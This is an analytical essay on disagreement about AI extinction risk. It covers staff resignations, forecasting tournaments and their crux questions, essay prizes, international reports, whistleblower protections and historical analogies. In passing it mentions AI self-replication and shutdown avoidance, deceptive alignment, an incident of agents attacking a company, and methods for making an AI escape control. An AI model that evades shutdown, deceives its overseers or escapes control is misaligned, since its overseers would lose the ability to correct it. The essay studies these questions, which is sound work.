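Yet he did not dispute his colleagues' estimates. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives express fears in private that they tone down for the press. Hubinger publicly agreed about the danger and added that researchers had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, though he considered the risk from today's models low. He kept his job. The two men therefore seem to differ less about the probability of catastrophe than about whether someone who believes in the danger should keep working at Anthropic, a difference that a survey of probabilities alone would miss.

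Hubinger's agreement supports what Coxon wrote about Hubinger, but it can't confirm what executives say in private or show that most people who build AI share the fear.

Unlike Hirschman's departing customers, Coxon told Anthropic and the public why he had left, and politicians and major news organisations reacted within days. He could have stated the same objections while employed, as Hubinger did, but would probably have attracted less attention, because giving up a good job shows that you mean what you say.

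### Letters and newspapers

Employees can also appeal to the public together. In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking AI companies to let employees criticise them and to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published another, *Pacing the Frontier*. A joint letter can give its signers leverage that a single critic usually lacks, because a company could not easily replace much of its research staff. Signing also lets people take a public position without giving up their salaries or influence inside the company.

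Critics of extinction forecasts use the press too. The Scripps News report includes a dispute about biological weapons, one way AI might kill everyone. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a superintelligent system could trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, replies that a design is only the first step. The components have to be combined in the right order and at the right temperature, and the whole thing fails if one is out of place. If a design were enough, he says, designing drugs would be very easy.

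Xing's argument makes one path to extinction look harder, which is useful to anyone whose risk estimate relies on that path. It will not persuade someone like Soares, who thinks a sufficiently intelligent system would find some path even if nobody can say which. Newspaper readers can follow both arguments, but few know enough about viruses to judge how much protection the practical difficulties give.

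### What nobody has counted

Nobody knows how many people leave AI research or AI safety because of their beliefs about catastrophe. One of the few figures comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. He told *Fortune* that August that about half of the roughly 30 people there who worked on the long-term dangers of AI had left. This was a critic's rough count at one company, and he thought that people had given up individually, so their reasons may have varied. Until that spring, OpenAI had also asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it and threatened those who refused with the loss of their shares, so the silence of people who left before then is poor evidence that they were content.

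People who leave AI safety because they have become less worried are probably harder to trace. They have little reason to say so, and if they take a well-paid job at an AI company, their careers look like those of people who wanted the money or more computing power. Others never enter the field, either because they find the danger absurd or because they fear making it worse.

Surveys do not fill this gap. The median among machine-learning authors rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but AI Impacts invites a new list of recent authors each time, so it cannot tell how many individuals changed their minds. It also thinks its sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the conferences it uses. A researcher who moves from a university to one of these companies may disappear from the survey whatever she believes. Coxon's claim about what the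 people building AI really think is therefore about a group whose views the surveys capture poorly. The Forecasting Research Institute returns to the same panel in each round, and could separate changes of mind from departures if it reported the earlier answers of people who dropped out.

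## Attempts to keep the disagreement over AI risk productive

Surveys record what people believe but don't give them a reason to reconsider it. In 2022 a team led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock offered money to people who could change one another's minds about the largest threats to humanity, including AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the contest, has been following up on the results since.

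### The 2022 tournament

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Some specialised in AI, biological weapons, nuclear war or climate change. The others were superforecasters, who had a record of predicting events unusually well, mostly less than two years ahead. From June to October, participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with fellow specialists or fellow superforecasters, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. The organisers designed these four stages to reward persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. Since nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, they also rewarded participants who accurately guessed what the others would predict.

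By the end, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at 12%, and the chance of extinction from AI at 3%. The median superforecaster put them at 2.13% and 0.38%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) gives these figures as background to a later study. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also found that neither side had materially changed the other's views in four months.

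Former participants who commented on the announcement partly blamed the format. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for feedback. Another had never learned much from an online comment thread and had wanted to talk to people. A reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts' final median may therefore partly reflect which experts had the patience to finish.

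The format in which people state a probability also affects their estimates. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave extinction risks about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An institute employee thought the format would affect the tournament's participants less. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could account for the whole gap between 3% and 0.38%.

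### Eight weeks of arguing about AI

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and one subject. It recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%, and eleven worried specialists, whom it expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Open Philanthropy, the large AI safety donor now called Coefficient Giving, paid for the study, and its staff recommended some of the worried participants.

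The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and could question specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Each participant had a video call with someone from the other side every two weeks. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for a question whose answer might change their estimates.

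| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried group | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. If AI took permanent control but left billions of people alive and prosperous, that would not count.

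Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had taken AI more seriously than expected after the release of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. A fourth said they now better understood how often other species had died out after humans appeared, which they may have learned from the discussions. So at least three of the six changed their estimates more because of the news than because of the sceptics.

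In *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Astral Codex Ten about the first tournament, the blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had not had time to absorb the case for AI risk. The second study, which was already over when he wrote, is fair evidence against this explanation. Rosenberg and colleagues asked each side for the other's best arguments, and the answers closely matched the other side's own. Sceptics knew that their opponents considered alignment an unsolved problem and expected competition to make companies careless. The worried group knew that sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everybody and distrusted long theoretical arguments without examples.

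Scholars in adversarial collaborations on other subjects don't often report a simple change of mind either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

### Questions that could change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, questions that would probably be answerable by 2030 and might change someone's estimate of the risk. The organisers turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. For each question, they estimated how likely the answer was to be yes and how high they would put the risk if it was.

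For these answers to be consistent, a person's present estimate must equal the average of her possible later estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Suppose a worried participant puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, her estimate must rise to 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising her estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. A person with a very low estimate must therefore think she is unlikely to be persuaded of a much higher one, however open-minded she is.

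The table gives group medians for some of the questions, all with a deadline of 2030.

| Event | Chance of it: worried / sceptics | Risk estimate if it happens: worried / sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% |
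| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% |
| Experts chosen by the worried group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.10% |
| American economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.10% |

Learning the answer to the question about evaluators would do most to bring the two sides together. A yes would multiply the median sceptic's estimate by ten, while a no would slightly reassure the worried group. But for a typical pair of opponents, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. These figures are also rough, since on a nearly identical version of the question, the worried group put the chance of a yes at 40% after ten minutes' thought and 25% after an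 hour's.

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked another company. This is closer to the real-world demonstration that sceptics wanted than anything available in 2023. It does not by itself answer the question, which requires evaluators to conclude that a model could do all three things outside the laboratory.

Each group would learn most if people like its own members changed their minds. If three of the named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the worried group's estimate would fall to 6%, while the sceptics' would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably not mere conformity, because people reasonably assume that colleagues they trust would change their minds only after learning something important. Even so, it suggests that how people respond to others' changes of mind depends heavily on whom they trust. A sceptic may not treat a rise or fall in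 alignment researchers' worry as evidence about AI.

The two sides were much closer on the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. Sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, of a set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Much of the disagreement was therefore about speed, although a deadline of 2100 made it seem to be about whether AI is dangerous at all.

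In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, readers argued about what to conclude from it. One suggested that the worried side relies on theory because it predicts a break with history, which the historical record cannot contain. Another agreed that this was probably why, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that fails to persuade clever people who have predicted well before is probably not good enough. The second reader is right that such arguments usually fail. But the superforecasters built their record on questions about the next year or two, which is weak evidence that they can judge the next seventy-five years.

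### How the short-run forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions that could be scored by September 2025. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on three language and mathematics benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while experts had given it 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which the median expert had expected in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035.

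The experts had given that result an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%, so someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI progress should now favour the experts by about 3.7 to 1. Multiplying in the other three results as if they were independent would be wrong, because the results probably all surprised people for the same reason, the rapid improvement of language models.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on clean energy. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, the experts by more. The experts may simply have expected technology to change quickly, which helped them more on AI than on energy. Across all the questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and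 neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule of predicting no change.

The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about long-term risk, so the resolved questions give no good reason to favor either estimate of extinction risk, 3% or 0.38%. More questions from both studies will resolve in 2030.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports newer forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, defined as AI that outdoes a top professional in every mainly non-physical job. If AGI does arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both groups thought it more likely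 than not that AI will cause a major harmful event by 2050. The panel has different members from the earlier studies, so this doesn't show that any individual sceptic has changed her mind. But at least on these questions, superforecasters no longer look more complacent than experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* suggests, based on recent benchmark results, that the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating the pace of AI progress.

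The institute's own summaries also attract criticism. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the forecasting company Good Judgment objected to a February 2026 post in which the institute called superforecasters "bullish" about AI systems beating them at prediction. Good Judgment thought the full report was much more guarded. Critics could find this problem, as they did with the question on AI progress that the institute reworded after readers complained, because the institute publishes the full reports behind its summaries.

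### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Donors have also offered money for arguments against their own views. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by people behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its estimates and invited readers to challenge them. It put the chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of AI at 15%, assuming that AGI arrived by 2070. Anyone who persuaded the fund to go below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million, and smaller changes would earn smaller prizes. The staff had to judge whether their minds had changed, so they arranged for superforecasters to look for good entries that the staff had wrongly rejected. FTX collapsed that November, before the entry deadline. The staff resigned, and the fund never awarded the main prizes.

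Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023, asking how likely AGI was by 2043 and how likely a catastrophe would be if AGI arrived by 2070. It divided $225,000 among six essays. Most of the winners gave reasons to expect less danger or to expect AGI to arrive later, even though Open Philanthropy was spending heavily to reduce the danger from AI.

One of the two top prizes went to Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, who argued that financial markets did not expect AGI soon. People have little reason to save if they expect to be rich or to die, so either expectation should raise interest rates. In a standard economic model, the interest rate after inflation is roughly people's impatience, plus the yearly chance that everyone dies, plus the expected growth of consumption multiplied by a number often set near one. With 1% for impatience and 2% for growth, the rate would be 3%.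 It would be 11% if investors expected 10% growth, and 8% if they expected 2% growth and a 5% yearly chance of extinction. Long-term rates in early 2023 were below 2%. However, investors may not have thought about AGI properly, and the few who had could not borrow enough to move world interest rates.

Quintin Pope won the other top prize. Some alignment researchers compare AI training to evolution, which shaped humans to have children, yet humans became intelligent enough to invent contraception. They worry that an AI system could also become much more capable and stop pursuing what its developers trained it to do. Pope replied that human abilities grew suddenly because people began passing knowledge from one generation to the next, which had barely happened before. AI developers already train systems on accumulated human knowledge, so he saw no reason to expect the same sudden jump. His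 argument weakens this analogy, but a system could become dangerous in other ways.

Another winner, David Wheaton, estimated a less than 1% chance that a system would by default become deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves well only to avoid correction. He thought a system would probably learn what its trainers wanted before it acquired long-term goals worth hiding. Alex Bates argued that an average can mislead when people are very unsure. If the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 30%, the average is 10.4%, yet the risk is 1% or less in two of the three cases. A donor deciding how much to spend should still care about the average, but might first pay to find out which case is true.

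The judges said they had sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected, which is a sensible way to encourage dissent. The contest produced criticism worth reading, but Open Philanthropy did not announce how far the winning essays had moved its estimates, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the contest changed any grants.

### Disagreement in international reports

Officials are more likely to read a committee's report than a prize essay. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who is worried about catastrophe, chaired it. More than 30 countries and several international organisations nominated advisers, but the authors controlled the text, which describes evidence and does not recommend policies.

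The authors explain that current AI systems lack the abilities needed to cause a loss of control but are improving in some relevant ones. They add that experts disagree widely, with some considering a loss of control implausible and others considering it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm would be so severe. They also consider it plausible that AI progress by 2030 could slow, continue steadily or accelerate sharply.

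Reporting that "some experts" hold a view is fairer than giving one agreed probability that half the contributors reject, but readers cannot tell whether "some" means three people or sixty. Morgan and Keith solved this problem for climate scientists in 1995 by printing every expert's probability distribution in one chart. The AI report could do the same with anonymous answers to a few precisely worded questions, and use the text to explain the reasons behind them.

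The United Nations General Assembly also established a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. The founding resolution limits how many members may share a nationality or employer, which should help bring in different views. It also provides for yearly summaries that inform governments without telling them what to do.

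Whether the panel has adopted rules for publishing disagreement matters more for dissenters than the number of countries its members come from. Even with a varied membership, readers may not see a minority's view unless the panel lets members who reject a finding attach their own reasons, as John Yudkin did in Britain in 1974. Such a note would be more useful if the majority published a reply. The panel could also copy the IPCC and publish outside reviewers' comments with its answers to them.

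### Critics inside AI companies

People who work at AI companies often know things that no tournament participant or committee member can find out. Until 2024, OpenAI demanded that departing employees promise never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised. The company told former employees that they could keep their shares and released most of them from the promise. In Hirschman's terms, OpenAI had let people exit but attached a financial penalty to using their voice afterwards.

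The thirteen people who signed the "right to warn" letter that June asked companies to end such agreements and not to punish employees who revealed confidential information about risks to the public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not protect them well enough, because those laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. Companies have reason to resist the second request, since an employee could be wrong about the danger and still give away a trade secret.

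California turned part of this into law with Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. It protects certain employees of companies that develop the most advanced AI models if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

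These special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. Someone who works on pretraining, as Jacob Coxon did, might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law would still protect a report of illegal conduct. The bill also doesn't give anyone a new right to take confidential documents to a newspaper.

The main clause of the California law protects employees who report dangers, but it does not help an employee who thinks her company exaggerates what its next model could do, perhaps to impress investors. She might have a claim under another part of the law, which forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but only if the company's claims go beyond an honest mistake. The end of OpenAI's non-disparagement terms helps doubters like her as much as it helps Kokotajlo,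 because former employees can now call the company reckless or call its warnings overblown.

Doubters who work for AI safety charities have different worries. A researcher who concludes that the danger is small has broken no rule, but the donor who pays her salary may reasonably decide to fund something else. A whistleblower law cannot solve this, because she has not uncovered a crime. A donor could help by promising another year of funding to grantees whose results undermine the case for their own work. Essay prizes are a poor substitute, because even a winner still needs a job afterwards.

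Most recently, in September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it, and Altman said that OpenAI would match this. Evaluators with another employer could examine models and records that the public never sees, without depending on the company for promotion. How much this helps will depend largely on whether the company can end their access or stop them from publishing. They should also be free to report that a model lacks a feared ability. In the 2023 study, the worried group said that such evidence would lower its estimates. The sceptics, in turn, would have more reason to trust an alarming report from evaluators who had also published reassuring ones.

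## Whether the four histories are precedents for AI safety

Several of these attempts copy arrangements from older sciences. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that a leading machine-learning conference build agreement among AI researchers, and cites the IPCC as a precedent. To those who think AI researchers are too divided, the paper answers that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first. Whether such precedents hold depends on an argument with five premises:

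1. The four histories are a fair guide to how scientific dissent works.
2. Institutions, and not only evidence, decided how the dissenters fared.
3. AI safety resembles the four fields in the respects that matter.
4. People enter and leave AI research selectively, which skews estimates of an AI catastrophe.
5. The remedies that helped the older fields would help here.

The other premises depend little on the fourth, since people can argue badly even in a field that nobody has left. But if any of the first three is false, the histories give little reason to believe the fifth.

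### Which dissenters people remember

People remember the rebels who turned out to be right. Scientific American's *The Empty Half of the Glass May Also Be Full* mentions two favourite examples, plate tectonics and Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity, which biologists ignored for three decades. It objects that such success stories "reflect a selection bias". The science writer Matt Ridley points out that although a scientific genius was quite probably once a heretic, it does not follow that a heretic is probably a genius.

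Suppose 1,000 scientists seriously dissent from their fields over a century and 20 of them are right. If historians write about 15 of those 20 but only 10 of the 980 who were wrong, 60% of the dissenters in their histories will have been right, compared with 2% of all dissenters.

Ridley adds that heretics who are right collect favourable evidence just as avidly as those who are wrong, so this behaviour doesn't help to tell the two groups apart. He suggested that a future Nobel prize might go to Henrik Svensmark, a Danish physicist who thinks cosmic rays affect the climate by helping clouds form. The IPCC has since judged the effect negligible.

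Popular stories also exaggerate how badly colleagues treated the winners. Lists of ridiculed geniuses sometimes include Christian Doppler, who ended his career as head of a physics institute in Vienna. The physicist James Trefil points out that Wegener was a respected member of the German scientific establishment and that Germans debated his book widely.

The four histories are less exposed to this bias than a list of geniuses, because most of their dissenters were not vindicated. Richard Lindzen was probably wrong about the size of his cloud effect, John Yudkin's main result did not replicate, and Richard Muller's own team refuted his suspicions. But all these people became well known, which limits what their cases can show. Frank Wentz's corrections show that outsiders with public data can fix a respected record, but not how often this happens. Nobody has traced the tenured sceptics who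 spent thirty years on a mistaken idea without changing their field. To get a fair sample, researchers might take every paper from a given year that contradicted its field's leading view and follow everyone who wrote one. Without such a sample, Wegener's success does not make anyone's dissent about AI more likely to be right.

### Evidence and institutions

Many dissenters lost because they were wrong, and Trefil thinks even Wegener's critics were correct to reject drift on the evidence available in the 1930s and 1940s. The measurements of Greenland's position were poor, and he points out that Europe and North America have so many rock formations that a few would match by chance. Trefil says earth scientists changed their minds in less than five years once magnetic data began to arrive in the mid-1960s. If the evidence explains what happened in geology, it should explain the other disputes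 more easily. Other researchers failed to reproduce Yudkin's result, and they would have failed even if he had kept his laboratory and his reputation.

But evidence alone can't explain why resistance was strongest in the United States, since Americans and Europeans could read the same papers. Institutions also affected what evidence existed, because the US Navy and a few universities had paid for much of the magnetic data.

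The best evidence for the second premise comes from outside the four fields. When leading biomedical researchers died, outsiders began to publish more in their subfields, though the deaths added no new evidence about biology. Even so, institutions seem to have had more effect on when scientists changed their minds, and who got the credit, than on what they eventually believed. Lawrence Morley lost most of the credit for his idea because journals rejected his paper, but the rejections delayed geology by only a few months. This weaker version of the premise still matters for AI, because a correct conclusion about a catastrophe is useful only if it comes in time to act on it.

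### How AI safety differs from the older fields

AI safety has no exact counterpart among the four fields. The entries below are rough.

| Feature | The four older fields | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Decisive for drift and for recent warming, partial for diet, absent for string theory | Frequent for present systems, absent for extinction |
| Size | From a few groups measuring old rocks to many thousands of climate and nutrition researchers | Perhaps one or two thousand people working full time |
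| Age | Established university subjects, though string theory became prominent only in 1984 | About 25 years, with much of the growth since 2020 |
| Money | Mostly governments and universities, with food companies active in nutrition | Largely private donors and AI companies |
| Public stakes | Low for drift and strings, high for climate and diet | High if the danger is real, and high if needless rules block useful technology |
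| Speed | Years or decades between important tests | Months between new models |

The most serious difference is feedback. A geologist who had rejected drift in 1930 could look at the magnetic stripes in 1966 and change his mind, but nobody could change their mind after an extinction. We would also learn little from years without a catastrophe. A risk of 1% a year implies about a 90% chance of surviving a decade, and a risk of 0.01% a year implies a 99.9% chance. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore favour the lower estimate by only 1.1 to 1.

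Warning signs can be more informative. In the 2023 study, both groups estimated the chance that evaluators would find by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The worried group said 25% and the sceptics said 1%. Such a finding would therefore favour the worried group's general picture of AI by 25 to 1, and its absence would favour the sceptics' by about 1.3 to 1, but neither result would settle the question of extinction. Short-run forecasts wouldn't settle it either, since accuracy on them in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk.

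AI researchers can therefore check many steps in the argument for catastrophe, but not the last one. This makes their position more like that of climate scientists than that of string theorists. Climate scientists can measure recent warming but must wait to learn how fast the ice sheets will collapse.

Some evidence also suggests that tests could narrow the disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses what prominent optimists and pessimists said about AI on a popular podcast, and finds that they differ mainly about causes and predictions, and much less about morals. People may not give their real reasons on a podcast, though. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly. Academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29. Researchers can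 already test parts of that claim on existing systems. The averages are shaky, because only 10% of the people Field contacted replied and most of the few safety researchers had been on the same Cambridge fellowship.

AI develops so quickly that a delay like Morley's could now outlast a generation of models, as could the several years the IPCC takes over each report. But the speed also helps, because AI researchers can often run an experiment in days, whereas Edward Irving needed years to measure enough Australian rocks.

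Three social differences make it harder to change sides in AI safety than it was in geology. An ethnography described in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) found close-knit networks with their own jargon, so a member who stops believing in the danger may lose friends as well as a research topic. AI companies can offer a worried researcher far more money to help build the systems she fears, which gives her a motive to conclude that they are safe. And one donor, Coefficient Giving, supplied roughly 70% of the 2025 grants listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), so its opinions carry unusual weight with anyone who needs a grant.

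### Sempere's selection argument

The fourth premise is about who takes part in the argument. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere observes that a small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments that advanced AI is dangerous, while no community has put the same effort into arguments against. He quotes a colleague's explanation. A person who hears the case and thinks the chance is below one in a million will probably do something else rather than become a professional dissenter. If someone pressed her for her reasons, they might sound weak, and the worried side would have good replies ready. If she spent several years working on those reasons, she might have a much better case.

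The colleague compares this to Christian apologetics, which has many more full-time defenders than full-time critics. He adds that the imbalance does not make a view wrong, since defenders of evolution once compiled similar collections of replies to creationists. Sempere put the chance of catastrophe at about 10%. He objects to people who treat it as nearly certain, and he distrusts the way newcomers to the San Francisco Bay Area tend to raise their estimates after they arrive. He suspects that local leaders reward people socially for being persuaded.

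Noosphere89 (2025), in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, quotes the economist Philip Trammell on a related effect. Suppose that 1,000 people hear an argument with five steps, and that at each step one in five of those still listening rejects it and leaves. Of the 410 who hear the last step, 328, or 80%, will accept the conclusion, so a poll of people who know the whole argument will find strong support for it. The believers can also truthfully say that four in five people who considered any particular objection rejected it, even though two thirds of the original audience rejected a step and left.

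In the comments, a reader called Raemon says he became more worried over about four years, partly because he read the critics and thought most had missed the main points. Noosphere89 agrees that bad replies are some evidence for a view, but thinks the evidence is limited because selection is usually so strong. That seems right, since part-time critics would tend to argue badly whether the theory was true or false. More people now argue the sceptical side at length, including Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and the founders of Mechanize, which should gradually make it fairer to compare the two sides' arguments.

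Selection can also remove worried people. Someone who believes that AI may kill everyone has a reason to avoid AI companies, or to resign as Jacob Coxon did, and her absence makes the remaining staff look calmer as a group. People who think AI will never amount to much have little reason to join them either. Even the AI safety community is hard to sample. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview study, aimed for a variety of opinions but missed people at both ends. It reports that everyone invited already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, and that nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose founder is among the most pessimistic people in the field.

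Broader surveys have gaps too. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, complained to Scientific American that AI Impacts had not drawn participants from the main conferences on AI and ethics. Response rates are also low. AI Impacts reports a rate of 15% for its 2023 survey and points out that a rival survey got 4%. Field reports that about 40% of AI Impacts' respondents gave catastrophic outcomes a chance above 10%. The true share of such people would be 18% if they were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, and 67% if they were a third as likely. The real distortion is probably smaller, because AI Impacts tried hard to avoid this kind of bias, but nobody knows its direction.

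Departures from either side can shift a group's average estimate, and in AI both sides have reasons to leave. The premise is therefore very plausible for particular groups. Estimates made inside the AI safety community, for example, are probably higher than they would be if unpersuaded people had stayed. But it doesn't follow that estimates across all AI researchers are too high.

### Delay and overconfidence

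If the danger is near, remedies that encourage more argument could do harm. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) describes how American cigarette executives met in December 1953 to discuss evidence that smoking was harmful, and chose to ask for more research instead of denying the findings outright. Other industries later copied them. A duty to answer every critic would suit a company that wanted to postpone regulation. Field also warns that scepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic, comparing it to scepticism about climate science, which has already delayed policy.

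The harm done by delaying a safety rule depends on the risk of catastrophe, which is the number in dispute. Suppose the risk is 1% a year and the rule would halve it. Two years of argument before governments adopt the rule would add one percentage point to the total risk. If the risk is 0.01% a year, the same delay would add a hundredth as much. People who disagree about the danger will therefore also disagree about how long to keep arguing.

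But acting with too much confidence also has drawbacks. Officials advised Americans to eat less fat without the diet trial that Edward Ahrens had asked for. A hasty AI rule could likewise address the wrong danger or do little except protect large companies from smaller competitors.

Kayser-Bril believes that AI companies reversed the tobacco strategy by exaggerating future dangers to distract politicians from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. He notes that some executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 but that none observed it. This is evidence of inconsistency, but it does not show that they were lying about the danger, since a worried executive might refuse to stop alone. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also covers several of the harms that he says the companies wanted politicians to forget.

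Some remedies can begin now. Governments can take precautions that are easy to reverse while researchers continue to argue, and evaluators can publish results as they go. The NeurIPS paper suggests trying to agree on how to measure risks before agreeing on how large they are. Its example is the release of AI models that anyone can download. Experts agree that the right question is how much such a model adds to what people could already do, but they disagree about the answer.

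Other remedies would need changes to suit AI. The *Epistemic Norms* paper proposes mandatory public sharing of research materials so that outsiders can check what a close-knit group claims. Unlike satellite temperature data, a working method for making an AI system escape its controls might hurt people if published. Evaluators may therefore have to check some results privately and publish only their conclusions, which is less convincing than open data.

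Independent funding has a similar problem. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues for several large donors because each would have different blind spots, and reports that charities ask in strategy meetings what Coefficient Giving will think. He concedes that more donors also means more chances for a harmful project to find a backer. If ten donors each independently had a 5% chance of approving such a project, the chance that at least one did would be about 40%. He answers that a few large donors who consult each other would run much less risk than this, and that a single donor has no equal to talk it out of a mistake. Lewars advises donors for a living and admits the conflict of interest, but his argument is sound, if limited. The risk of funding something harmful is smaller in physics, where a badly chosen rival programme mostly wastes money.

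### Two rival readings

Even someone who accepts all five premises has to decide who the dissenters are. On one reading, people who doubt the danger are a suppressed minority facing a rich orthodoxy. Fortune (2025) reports that David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, said that public distrust of AI was manufactured. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion in funding for work on existential risk largely to a few donors connected with effective altruism. Critics of AI also object to how they are labelled. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 attacks an essay in which the head of an AI company accused unnamed pundits of "AI denialism", although that dispute is about the whole AI project, not only extinction.

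On the other reading, AI safety researchers are in the position of the drifters, and mainstream computer science ignored them. A commenter on *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML* had tried to discuss large-scale risks with colleagues at a big technology company's AI laboratory. The commenter says that most engineers think about ethics at work only as far as others reward them for it. In Field's survey, a third of respondents had never heard of the alignment problem or had heard only the name.

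| What must be true | Sceptics as the suppressed minority | AI safety researchers as the drifters |
|---|---|---|
| Others shut them out | Sceptics lose posts or grants that worried researchers with equally good records receive | Computer scientists rejected good work, and its authors had not simply chosen to publish elsewhere |
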